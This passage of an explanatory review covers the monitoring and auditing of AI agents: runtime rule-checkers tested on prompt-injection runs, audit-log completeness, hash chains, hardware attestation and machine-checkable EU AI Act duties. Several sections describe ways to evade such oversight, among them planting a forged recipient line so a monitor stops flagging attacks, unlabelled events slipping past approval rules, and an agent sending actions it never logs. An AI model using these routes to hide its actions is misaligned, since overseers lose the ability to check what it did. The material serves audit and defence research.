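In a fourth set of tasks, both models gained 14 points. With 43 to 57 tasks in each set, the standard errors are five to eight points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The researchers call the added delay negligible.

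They also ran AgentSpec on some of the same tasks, using rules they had generated themselves. In one task, the user asked for a business-class seat that the manual didn't allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an economy seat, and in five runs the agent booked no flight. The developers of a rival system made this comparison, but it shows why counting blocked violations isn't enough.

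The monitor in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks "eventually" rules only after the run ends. During the run, it enforces only rules whose violation it can detect before the end. Blocking a forbidden call once, with a warning, improved compliance for five of seven models and slightly reduced it for the other two. A stricter version, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, gave three of the seven models their lowest scores. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent halfway through a transaction can do harm.

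### An approval rule with no approvals to read

A more expressive language doesn't help if the trace lacks the events needed to check the rule. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of the payment rule, each requiring prior approval for one type of risky action, such as paying, deleting or sharing. They wrote the rules in a temporal logic with variables and clock times, and ran an existing monitor called MonPoly on recorded runs.

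AgentDojo is a public set of runs in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o (70%) and 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29%). In about half of the successful attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call. In another 18%, it came at that call, which would still be in time for a monitor that can block the call.

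None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs contained an approval, because the user in AgentDojo gives one instruction and says nothing afterwards. Every risky action therefore broke the rule, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The false alarms were correct under the formula, but it required an approval that the user had no chance to give in the test.

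A rule that used information in the trace worked better, flagging a payment only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the account's records. On banking tasks, this cut false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 ordinary runs, but the share of successful attacks it caught also fell, from 79% to 70%. AgentDojo records no clock times, so the researchers tested rules with time limits on logs they wrote themselves. One such rule allows an agent to export data only within 24 hours of consent. MonPoly passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours.

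### What the monitor takes on trust

The logic guarantees a correct verdict only if the reported events are true and the monitor can tell which of the rule's terms apply to them. An attacker may be able to forge an event. The improved payment rule treated a recipient as known if the name had appeared in a field marked "sender" or "recipient". When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in that format, 94% of the flagged banking runs no longer raised an alarm. They then changed the rule to accept a recipient only from the reply to a lookup the agent had made. This stopped the attack without changing any other result, but it would not help if someone had compromised the lookup tool.

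Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that a model saying an action is approved is not evidence of approval. The approval has to come from a source that the agent can't write to, and the monitor must be able to match it to the right action. In one of Ferrando's tests, a manager's approval for one incident was followed by a report about another. The monitor blocked the report when events carried an incident label. It allowed the report when the label was missing, because the run then looked exactly like a permitted one, and no formula over those events could tell the two apart.

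Matching events to a rule's terms also takes interpretation. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names, and at first the approval keyword "ack" matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After they corrected this and a similar mistake, the share of attacks detected rose from 62% to 70%. On 54 hand-labelled tool names, 90% of the classes that the corrected keywords assigned were right, and they assigned 84% of the classes they should have. MENTOR instead uses a language model to turn free text, such as a reply about a distance, into a fixed label. This handles more varied wording, but it makes an otherwise deterministic check depend on a model's output.

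A monitor that blocks actions must also distinguish attempts from completed actions. If it stops an unapproved payment but counts the attempt as a payment, the payment rule is false for the rest of the run. A monitor that blocks whenever the rule is false will then stop every later payment, including approved ones. Ferrando's solution is to check whether the current request is permitted given what has happened so far, and to keep the failed attempt in a separate audit record. The monitor can still block only the actions that pass through it, and a payment made by another route would leave the verdict at "presumably true".

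## An agent's emails: which records can settle a claim

A firm says of its AI agent that "a person approves every external email". While the agent runs, a monitor can block any unapproved email that passes through it. An auditor checking in April what the agent did in March has only the records to go on, and some may be missing because the firm lost them or never made them.

Zhao and colleagues examine this claim in a worked example about an agent that summarises a firm's documents and emails them. They constructed the records to teach the method and didn't run an agent, so the example doesn't test how well the method works in a real audit.

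### From the sentence to an auditable claim

The firm's sentence doesn't specify a policy, a period or what counts as approval. The EU AI Act's logging duty doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't name the records that settle a particular claim. Zhao and colleagues therefore rewrite the sentence before looking at any records:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | P-7, version 3: every external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that a signed-in person approved before sending, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash |
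| Scope | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, which the agent writes; the grant log, which the authorisation server writes; the delivery log, which the mail gateway writes |
| Decision rule | One email that violated P-7 contradicts the claim. Evidence that the records cover every email in scope, and that each one complied, supports it. Anything else leaves it undetermined. |

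The authorisation server issues permissions, called grants, and logs who approved them. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Every external email has to pass through the gateway. The teams that run the gateway and the server are separate from the team that runs the agent.

The new claim is narrower than the old one. It covers only emails with attachments, and it allows a person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient with a single grant. Someone who read the firm's original sentence probably wouldn't expect either of these.

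### Five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues then imagine five situations an auditor might face. The last column gives the verdict if that row were all the evidence available:

| State | Evidence | The email | The March claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration lets it email any address and includes an approval step | – | undetermined |
| B | For email tx-19, all three logs agree, and the server shows a prior approval | complied | undetermined |
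| C | Email tx-23 has a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the complete grant log has no grant for it | violated P-7 | contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant for email tx-31, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | undetermined | undetermined |
| E | The gateway delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has three, and no grant matches the fourth | undetermined | undetermined |

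The configuration in state A shows only what the agent could do, so it can't settle a claim about what the agent did. State B settles the claim for a single email. The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered an attachment with the approved hash to the approved recipient. Other emails that month could still have been sent without approval.

The firm is most likely to dispute state C, because a user apparently clicked "confirm" on tx-23. But the agent's own interface recorded that confirmation, so it is weak evidence that a person approved anything. A draft internet standard for AI agents (IETF, 2026) says that an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorisation. The verdict still depends on the wording of P-7. Under the firm's original wording, tx-23 might count as approved, so the auditor would have to leave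 it undetermined.

In state D, the auditor can't tell whether the grant never existed or disappeared with the log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this more generally: if every relevant record lacks a field that the policy needs, no other logging can settle whether an action complied. Zhao and colleagues note that the IETF draft's minimum list for audit records includes the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient, so a log that met the minimum could be useless for checking P-7.

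State D also creates a bad incentive, because a firm that loses an incriminating log gets "undetermined" instead of "contradicted". Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. Reporting it separately deters firms only if the failure has its own consequences.

The fourth email in state E has three possible explanations: the agent sent it by a route that it doesn't log, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the same account. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent had sent this one and reach a verdict on it, even without knowing why the agent's log had no entry for it. An auditor with the evidence from all five states would find that tx-23 contradicts the March claim, whatever the truth about the two undetermined emails.

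### Two histories with the same records

Zhao and colleagues' central result explains why so many of these verdicts are "undetermined". Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which lists two emails, each with a valid grant. At least two histories fit this log:

- **History 1:** the agent sent those two emails and no others. The claim is true.
- **History 2:** the agent also sent a third email without a grant and didn't log it. The claim is false.

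Suppose also that the check is sound. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The check reads only the records, and the records are the same in both histories, so it must return the same verdict in both.
2. If that verdict were "supported", it would be wrong in history 2.
3. If it were "contradicted", it would be wrong in history 1.
4. The check must therefore return "undetermined".

The reasoning resembles supervaluation, but here the gaps include events that nobody recorded.

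The result makes the claim much easier to contradict than to support. An auditor can contradict it with one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete grant log that contains no grant for that email. The agent broke P-7 in every history that fits those records, so no further record can change the conclusion.

To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out every history with an unapproved email. The agent's own log can't establish this, however long it is, because the agent could have sent an unapproved email without logging it. The log would be the same either way, so the check must return "undetermined". The same argument applies to approvals that only the agent records, since the log could look identical if no person had approved anything.

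To be supported, the claim must therefore be covered by a record that the audited party doesn't write, such as the gateway's log. If that log is complete for March and the auditor can match a prior grant to every delivery the agent might have made, the claim is supported. It then doesn't matter who used the shared account, because all of those emails complied.

These results depend on two assumptions. Zhao and colleagues assume that the gateway and the server accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent may leave out actions but never invents them. State C needs the second assumption because the gateway shows only which account sent tx-23, while the agent's own log identifies the agent as the sender. This assumption is reasonable for an entry that counts against the agent, but software can log things that never happened.

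Whether a record is independent also depends on whom the reader suspects. All three record-keepers work for the same firm, so the gateway's log may satisfy an internal auditor who suspects only the agent's team, but it would be less convincing to a customer who suspects the whole firm.

### Why a valid hash chain can hide a missing email

Vendors often offer signed or "tamper-proof" logs as evidence that nothing is missing. Many of these logs use a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

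*hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)*

If someone changes entry 5 and nothing else, its hash no longer matches. Whoever keeps the log could recompute all the later hashes too, so a careful auditor also wants a checkpoint, which is a copy of a recent hash that another party holds. Neither the chain nor the checkpoint helps with an email that the agent never logged, because the chain simply connects the entries on either side of the gap:

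| Problem with the agent's log | Detected by the chain alone? | Detected with an outside checkpoint? | Detected with the gateway's log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rewrites an old entry and recomputes the hashes | No | Yes, if the checkpoint covers the entry | Yes, if the gateway recorded the same detail |
| The newest entries disappear | No | Yes, if the checkpoint covers them | Yes |
| The agent never logs an email | No | No | Yes |

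Numbering the entries helps only if the agent doesn't assign the numbers. In the *HANSARD* (2026) design, separate witness programs number the events on each channel, so an omission leaves a visible gap. An action on a channel without a witness still leaves no trace.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents. The harness, which is the software that runs an agent's model and carries out its tool calls, usually also writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness, aider, then altered aider to log falsely. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness, and comparing the two logs exposed all 28 faults.

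The zero out of 28 was predictable, because a hash chain protects entries only after the harness has written them. A later test tells us more about the outside log. The researchers set their comparison rules in advance, made one change to each of 66 new records, and detected 64 of the changes, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

Reading the log carefully is a poor substitute. On a different set of 115 altered records and their originals, 20 people working in groups of three flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The AI model that flagged the most altered copies flagged 85% of them, but also 42% of the originals.

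Logs can also be incomplete unintentionally. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. It sometimes rejected a model's reply, for example because the reply contained several tool calls, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls did not run, so the logs omitted attempts rather than completed actions, but nothing in the logs showed that anything was missing.

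Logs can also omit completed actions. According to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*, a flaw in the assistant reportedly let users read and summarise files without creating an audit entry, until Microsoft fixed it in August 2025.

A crash can also erase log entries without making the log's hash chain fail verification. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies a service that decides whether an agent may act and logs each decision in a hash chain. In one set-up, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Across five runs with crashes, the log lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out, yet every chain still verified. When the service waited for the disk before answering, the log lost no decisions in 70 runs with injected faults. But in those runs, thousands of logged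 decisions reached the agent's software too late or not at all, so an "allow" entry doesn't show that the action took place.

### Labels that point to the next step

"Undetermined" doesn't tell an auditor whether to request a file, repair one or look for a new source. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a format for agent records with more specific labels. It has separate records for the decision to allow an action, the instruction to carry it out, the report that it ran, and its observed effect. A program compares these records and returns one of five states for each check. The examples below apply the states to emails:

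| State | Example | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|
| SATISFIED | The attachment that the agent sent has the approved hash | Moves on to the next check |
| FAILURE | The two hashes differ | Investigates the email |
| MISSING | The file contains no record of the agent sending the email | Asks for the record |
| NOT_EVALUATED | The approval record is corrupt, so the program can't compare the hashes | Gets a valid copy and runs the check again |
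| INDETERMINATE | One record says the agent sent the email and another says sending failed, and neither has a reliable time | Looks for another source, such as the gateway |

The last three states are all forms of "undetermined", and each has a different remedy. INDETERMINATE also covers some conflicts between records, which Belnap's logic would mark as "both".

A summary then combines the checks. It is FAILURE if any check failed, INCOMPLETE if none failed but any is missing, not evaluated or indeterminate, and SATISFIED otherwise. This works like "and" in Kleene's tables. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) uses the same order of precedence for checking changes to an agent's stored memory. If one check failed and another is missing its record, an auditor who reads only the summary could miss the lost record, so Abak keeps all the individual results.

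AIREP checks only the records it receives, so SATISFIED means that those records agree. If the agent sent an extra email and no record of it reached AIREP, every check could still pass. AIREP also seems to treat absent records more cautiously than Zhao and colleagues' rule does. It would probably mark the grant for tx-23 as MISSING, because it has no rule for concluding from a complete grant log that nobody issued one. That caution avoids false accusations, but here AIREP would miss a real violation.

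AIREP is experimental. Abak used mostly synthetic records to test whether the software follows its own specification, and did not measure whether the extra states help auditors.

### Hardware evidence about which agent ran

Each entry in the agent's log gives the agent's version as 2.4.1, but the agent's own software writes that number. If someone had swapped in a different model, the log could look the same. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes adding evidence from a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It works in four steps:

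1. As the computer starts, the chip stores measurements (hashes) of the software that loads. Sokolov adds a measurement of the AI model.
2. An outside verifier sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the measurements together with a value computed from the random number and the outcome in the agent's log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected ones.

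The result is one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | The measurements match and the evidence is fresh | Accepts the version and goes on to check the approvals |
| Contested | The signature is valid but the measurements don't match | Finds out what was running, starting with whether someone installed an update without changing the expected values |
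| Expired | The evidence is too old, or a key or expected value has lapsed | Looks for valid evidence from the time of the email |

An "expired" result may be impossible to fix for a past action. A new reading in April shows what the computer is running then, not what it ran on 6 March, so the firm has to collect this evidence as the agent works.

Sokolov keeps these labels separate from the verdict on approval, which can be authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. An email can be both authorised and contested if its approval is valid but a different model sent it. That email would still comply with P-7, which doesn't mention the model, but it would contradict a claim that only version 2.4.1 was in use. It would also give the auditor a reason to trust the agent's log less, but no reason to doubt the server's or gateway's logs.

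In a small test, Sokolov's set-up returned the right label for a normal run, a changed model measurement and a replayed old reading, and it rejected a forged outcome. The test used a chip emulated in software, a synthetic action record and a made-up value in place of the model's hash, so it shows that the steps work together but not that real hardware would resist an attacker. An "attested" log can also be incomplete, because a computer running SWE-agent exactly as released could pass and still leave gaps in the log.

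### The costs of a second record

A second record takes storage and time. The log that Dai and colleagues kept outside the harness took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although they estimate that 1.08 times would have been enough. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and recording it securely typically added 8.3 milliseconds. In Shaw's system, which ran on one laptop, a single customer could make about 58 decisions per second, far more than an agent that emails documents is likely to need.

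Under a strict rule of no action without a record, the agent has to stop whenever the record-keeper fails, which is the larger operational drawback. If the firm lets the agent continue, some actions during that period will go unchecked.

Whoever keeps the second record must also be honest. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator of their outside log is honest, but they also compared the log with the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. Email recipients hold copies that the firm can't alter. An auditor can use these to check known emails but not to find unknown ones, because the auditor has to know whom to ask.

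*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes an agent that sends emails for customers and a log that stores each recipient, subject line and message. Such logs also raise privacy problems, because they are deliberately hard to change and may last for years, so personal data in them is difficult to delete. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data, but the audited firm often holds the key and can still read it.

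Zhao and colleagues recommend storing only the fields that the decision rule needs. For P-7, the gateway could record the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the sending program, but not the text of the email. If the attachment is one of a few standard forms, however, anyone with those forms can identify it by hashing each one and comparing the results, a weakness that Abak also points out. The recipient's address must stay readable so that the auditor can tell whether it was external.

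### Rules about meaning

P-7 is checkable because it mentions only recipients, hashes, times and grants. Records of these may not settle whether the agent followed a rule never to email confidential client information. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message without showing whether it contained private data.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can settle a legal question about an agent's actions only if it contains labels that put data into the relevant legal category and links that show how events are related. In one example, an agent reads secret information about a company deal, and another agent at the same firm messages the trading desk. Both actions are permitted, and the firm has a problem only if the message used the secret information. The log therefore needs a label for the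 secret source and a link from that source to the message.

These additions depend on a person or a model to decide which documents are confidential, and a wrong label produces a wrong verdict even if the log is complete. Links can also break. Janssen lists summarising among the steps that can destroy the trail from a source to a message, and the firm's email agent summarises documents as part of its job. Janssen has planned an experiment to test whether experts answer such questions better with labels and links than with a plain log, but has not reported results.

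No log can show what the approver understood, either. A grant shows that someone signed in to a particular account approved an email, but not that they read the attachment. People asked to approve every email separately may start clicking without looking, so Zhao and colleagues prefer grants for limited batches. The server could also record how long each request was open. If a request with a long attachment was open for only two seconds, that would suggest nobody read it, though an attachment could also go unread in a request left open for ten minutes.

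## Writing the EU AI Act's duties as logic and as code

Zhao and colleagues could reword the claim about the email agent until the available records could settle it, because the firm had written its own policy. Anyone checking compliance with a law must work with the wording as it stands. This is hard with the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, because its duties depend on one another and it uses words with no fixed meaning, such as "appropriate".

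The EU AI Act's most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Articles 9 to 15 require risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logs, instructions for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some researchers write these duties as logic to work out who has to do what, while others write them as code that tests a particular system.

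### When the duties apply

Articles 9 to 15 do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The lawmakers' reasons include delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

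Some systems will stay exempt after those dates. If a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) sold the first unit of a model before the date, the duties apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the condition is roughly:

*The duties apply if the system is high-risk, and its start date has passed, and (the model first went on sale on or after that date, or its design has changed significantly since).*

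If two companies sell identical credit scorers, one from November 2027 and the other from January 2028, only the second scorer has to meet Articles 9 to 15. In ordinary logic, "if the duties apply, the system meets them" is true whenever the duties don't apply. A checker using that formula would return "supported" for the first scorer however badly it worked, and the scorer's seller could advertise the result. A check of legal duties therefore needs a further verdict, "not applicable".

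### Why a duty needs its own operator

Writing the main duty as an ordinary rule, "if a system is high-risk, it complies", leads to a contradiction whenever a high-risk system fails to comply, because the rule states as fact that every high-risk system complies.

Deontic logic avoids this with an operator for obligation. O(p) means "it ought to be that p", so O(p) and ¬p can both be true, and together they describe a violation. A prohibition is O(¬p), and p is permitted when O(¬p) is false. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) matches these three categories to the Act's wording, in which "shall" usually marks an obligation, "shall not" a prohibition, and "may" or "is empowered to" a permission.

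In the standard version of the logic, O(p) is true when p holds in every ideal situation, meaning one in which everyone does what they ought to. The logic assumes that at least one ideal situation exists, so O(p) and O(¬p) can't both be true.

### When breaking one duty creates another

Many duties in the Act begin only when someone has broken another one. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. In one of Lawniczak and Benzmüller's examples, a high-risk system must comply with the Act's requirements, and if it doesn't, the provider must inform the authorities. Write c for "the system complies" and i for "the provider informs the authorities of non-compliance". With a name for each sentence, a naive encoding is:

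| Name | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance duty | The system ought to comply | O(c) |
| Reporting duty | If it does not comply, the provider ought to inform the authorities | ¬c → O(i) |
| No false reports | It ought to be that the provider does not report a system that complies | O(c → ¬i) |
| Breach | The system does not comply | ¬c |

All four sentences seem reasonable together, but the formulas contradict each other:

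1. The breach and the reporting duty give O(i), so the provider informs the authorities in every ideal situation.
2. By the compliance duty, the system complies in every ideal situation. By the ban on false reports, the provider then doesn't inform the authorities in any of them, which gives O(¬i).
3. O(i) and O(¬i) can't both be true.

Standard deontic logic has only one set of ideal situations, in which nothing has gone wrong, but the reporting duty applies after something has gone wrong.

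Moving the bracket, so that the reporting duty becomes O(¬c → i), removes the contradiction but also the duty, because O(i) no longer follows from the breach. The new formula would also be true with any other act in place of reporting, since the system complies in every ideal situation. For example, it would be equally true that "it ought to be that, if the system does not comply, the provider destroys its records".

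Dropping the ban on false reports instead wouldn't remove the problem. The ban isn't in the Act. Lawniczak and Benzmüller added it as implicit, and they note in a footnote on a similar example that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not". With "need not", the derivation above fails. But a report of non-compliance is truthful only if the system doesn't comply, so if every ideal situation contains such a truthful report, the system fails to comply in every ideal situation, which contradicts the compliance duty.

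### Duties with a condition attached

Dyadic deontic logic has an operator with two places. O(i | ¬c) means "given that the system does not comply, the provider ought to inform the authorities". One way to give this a meaning, used in a system by the logician Lennart Åqvist, is to rank the possible situations:

| Rank | Does the system comply? | Does the provider report non-compliance? |
|---|---|---|
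| Best | Yes | No |
| Middle | No | Yes |
| Worst | No | No |

A conditional obligation O(a | b) is true if a holds in the best situations where b holds. The system complies in the best situation overall, so O(c) is true. The best situation where it doesn't comply includes a report, so O(i | ¬c) is true. The best situation where it complies has no report, so O(¬i | c) is true. All three obligations are consistent with the breach, ¬c, because the duties to report and not to report have different conditions.

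Lawniczak and Benzmüller used a related logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which separates ideal obligations from actual ones, and encoded the example in the proof assistant Isabelle. A model finder found a situation in which all the formulas are true, so they are consistent. Isabelle proved that the provider ought to inform the authorities. The researchers also tested whether the rules implied a duty to "kill everyone", as contradictory rules would, and the model finder showed that these rules did not.

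### What the formulas leave out

The example simplifies the law. The European Commission's *Article 20* page gives two separate triggers:

| Trigger | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| It considers, or has reason to consider, that the system does not conform to the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and tell distributors and, where applicable, others in the supply chain |
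| The system presents a risk as the Act defines it, and the provider becomes aware of this | Investigate the causes and inform the authorities |

Under Lawniczak and Benzmüller's formula, a provider would have to report even a fault that poses no such risk, which Article 20 doesn't require. The formula also leaves out what the provider knew. A provider with good reason to suspect a fault has to act even if the system later turns out to conform, so an auditor needs evidence of what the provider knew, such as complaints and internal test results, as well as evidence about the system. For this part of the Act, Lawniczak and Benzmüller propose epistemic logic, which has operators for knowledge and belief.

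Other parts of the Act would need logics for time, exceptions, vague terms and the duties of particular parties. These logics are harder to automate. The researchers encoded one logic of agents and duties, but the model finder could not confirm that the logic was consistent, presumably because it has only infinite models. A simpler extension worked, but the tool found only models with at most two possible situations.

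The encoding of Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI, shows how a faulty translation can pass such tests. The text that Lawniczak and Benzmüller quote bans some kinds of social scoring, no matter who carries them out. The formula limits the ban to systems used by public authorities or on their behalf, perhaps because an earlier draft of the Act had that limit. Under the formula, a private company's scoring system would not be banned.

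In all these experiments, "the system complies with the requirements" is a single symbol, and someone has to tell the program whether it is true. The program derives the consequences of breaching Articles 9 to 15 without representing what those articles require.

### Governance-as-Code

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, try to supply that missing answer. They wrote 43 criteria that a program can pass or fail, grouped them into six modules, and built them into the automated steps that software goes through before and after release:

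| Module | Articles | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 10, 11, 53 | 7 | The base model's supplier has published a machine-readable summary of its training data |
| Risk registry | 9 | 8 | A change to the documents a chatbot searches triggers a new assessment |
| Robustness testing | 15 | 9 | The system resists a declared share of attacks |
| Output monitoring | 10, 13 | 5 | Advice does not vary with the user's implied age or income |
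| Oversight hooks | 14 | 7 | An irreversible action waits for a person's approval |
| Audit logging | 12 | 7 | An assessor can search the log by article number |

The criteria reproduced every finding from manual audits of two companies' systems. These were a high-risk advisory chatbot that answers 12,000 queries a day, with eight findings, and a system that wrote marketing text, with four. For the chatbot, using the criteria took 18 hours of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing failures that the program had flagged.

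One finding shows why continuous checks help. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing the risk. Over three rebuilds, the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The program detected the first rebuild by comparing hashes of the collection.

Twelve findings on two systems are not much evidence, and it is unclear how much the people who ran the program already knew of the auditors' findings. Three of the marketing system's four failures also aren't breaches of the Act, though they may be useful advice. They fall under Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply only to high-risk systems, and Paul and Nandy classify this system as limited-risk. The fourth, a missing machine-readable mark on generated content, concerns a separate duty. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had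 until 2 December 2026 to meet it.

Paul and Nandy say their framework assumes that someone has already settled the risk classification. The marketing system's results show that the program also has to use that classification. Otherwise it reports "contradicted" where the right verdict is "not applicable".

### The number that replaces "appropriate"

The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires "an appropriate level" of robustness and gives no figure. A program needs one, so Paul and Nandy calculate a threshold:

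*threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)*

The baseline is the robustness that the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop from that claim that is acceptable. The floor is a minimum taken from the state of the art, such as a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official standard. With an invented floor of 85% of attacks resisted and a tolerance of three points, the formula gives:

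| Provider's claim | Threshold | Verdict on a system that resists 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 94% | fail |
| 90% | 87% | pass |
| 80% | 85% | pass |

A system that fails under an ambitious claim could pass if its provider had claimed less. This is a reasonable way to hold providers to their claims, but a strange meaning for "appropriate", which ought to depend on what the system does and whom it could hurt. It also rewards providers for making modest claims. Only the floor limits this, and somebody has to choose the benchmark that sets it.

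So the provider chooses the baseline, and the provider or the organisation deploying the system declares the tolerance. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that these choices currently rest on expert judgement, and they respond by recording each number with its source so that an assessor can dispute it. This is better than hiding the figure in a program, but a pass still means only that the system met a threshold its own provider largely set. They report that attacks got prohibited advice out of the chatbot 8% of the time and that this broke the threshold, but they don't give the threshold's value alongside the result.

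Official figures may come later, since Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Until then, a checker could test a system against every defensible threshold, as one can test every reasonable reading of a vague claim. If experts would accept any threshold from 85% to 95%, a system that resists 97% of attacks is robust enough under all of them, and one that resists 90% is undetermined because it meets only some of them.

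### Choices behind the other numbers

Even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous. People reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, and Paul and Nandy's program flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If "detect" means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 answers are enough, only nine more than were reviewed. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, the company could need about 370.

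The test for bias replaces "possible biases" with eight measurable features of an answer, such as how strongly it recommends something and how often it hedges. The program sends the same request with different hints about the user's age, income, region or gender. The system passes if none of the eight features shows a statistically significant difference between groups. But a small test rarely finds a significant difference even when there is one, so a provider could pass by sending few requests. Unless a criterion of this kind also sets a minimum number of requests, a claim can be labelled "supported" when it should be "undetermined". Paul and Nandy sent 500 requests to the chatbot and found differences in three features.

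Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, also record a justification for each threshold. They tested a credit-scoring model on a public German dataset. One check compares outcomes for women and men and requires a ratio above 0.80. They took this threshold from the four-fifths rule used by the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, so the check applies an American employment standard to European credit.

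The results table gives a ratio of 0.818, which passes. The paper also reports that 35.16% of women and 27.68% of men had the "positive" outcome, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The shares who did not have that outcome are 64.84% and 72.32%, a ratio of 0.90, which would pass. The record therefore has to justify the 0.80 threshold and also specify which outcome, which people and which stage of the process the ratio describes.

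### A missing field: failed or unknown?

Any program of this kind also needs a way to handle missing evidence. The system in *AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) handles it strictly. It covers cybersecurity standards and the EU's data protection law rather than the AI Act, but the same choice arises for the AI Act. Each rule lists conditions on named fields, and a condition counts as satisfied only if someone supplied the field and its value meets the requirement. The verdict is COMPLIANT if all the conditions are satisfied, PARTIAL if some are, and NON-COMPLIANT if none are.

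One rule requires a company to encrypt data in storage and in transit, with encryption covering at least 95% of its data. In the researchers' example, coverage was 85% because one database was waiting for an upgrade. The table adds four invented cases and compares AspisAI's verdicts with those from Kleene's three-valued "and":

| In storage | In transit | Coverage | AspisAI | Three-valued rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
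| yes | yes | 97% | COMPLIANT | supported |
| yes | yes | 85% | PARTIAL | contradicted |
| yes | yes | not supplied | PARTIAL | undetermined |
| no | not supplied | not supplied | NON-COMPLIANT | contradicted |
| not supplied | not supplied | not supplied | NON-COMPLIANT | undetermined |

Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues report that their program doesn't distinguish missing evidence from failing evidence in numerical comparisons. For example, a company that encrypts 85% of its data gets the same verdict and the same score, two out of three, as one that encrypts everything but forgot to enter the figure. An empty file gets the worst verdict.

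It makes sense to count a gap in the evidence against the provider, because the provider usually has the evidence or can produce it, while a regulator can't. Strictness also removes a reason to hide bad results. Under the three-valued rule, a company with 85% coverage could improve its verdict from "contradicted" to "undetermined" by leaving the field blank, but under AspisAI's rule it would gain nothing.

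A company also cannot pass the check by rewording the requirement, as the bank with the missing test result could under the closed-world assumption, because in AspisAI a condition on a missing field fails however it is phrased. For some duties, missing records are themselves a breach, since Article 11 requires technical documentation and Article 12 requires logs.

The argument against treating missing evidence as failure is that the verdict can be wrong about the system. An engineer who reads that encryption has failed may spend a week on a database that was already encrypted, and a buyer comparing two products can't tell the insecure one from the badly documented one. The law also separates the two kinds of failure. For systems supervised by the EU's AI Office, the European Parliament and Council put fines for giving the Office incomplete or misleading answers under a different provision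 from fines for breaking the Act's other rules.

A strict rule also gives providers a reason to submit something, whether or not it is true. AspisAI accepts whatever value a company declares, so typing "97%" fills the gap as well as an encryption report would.

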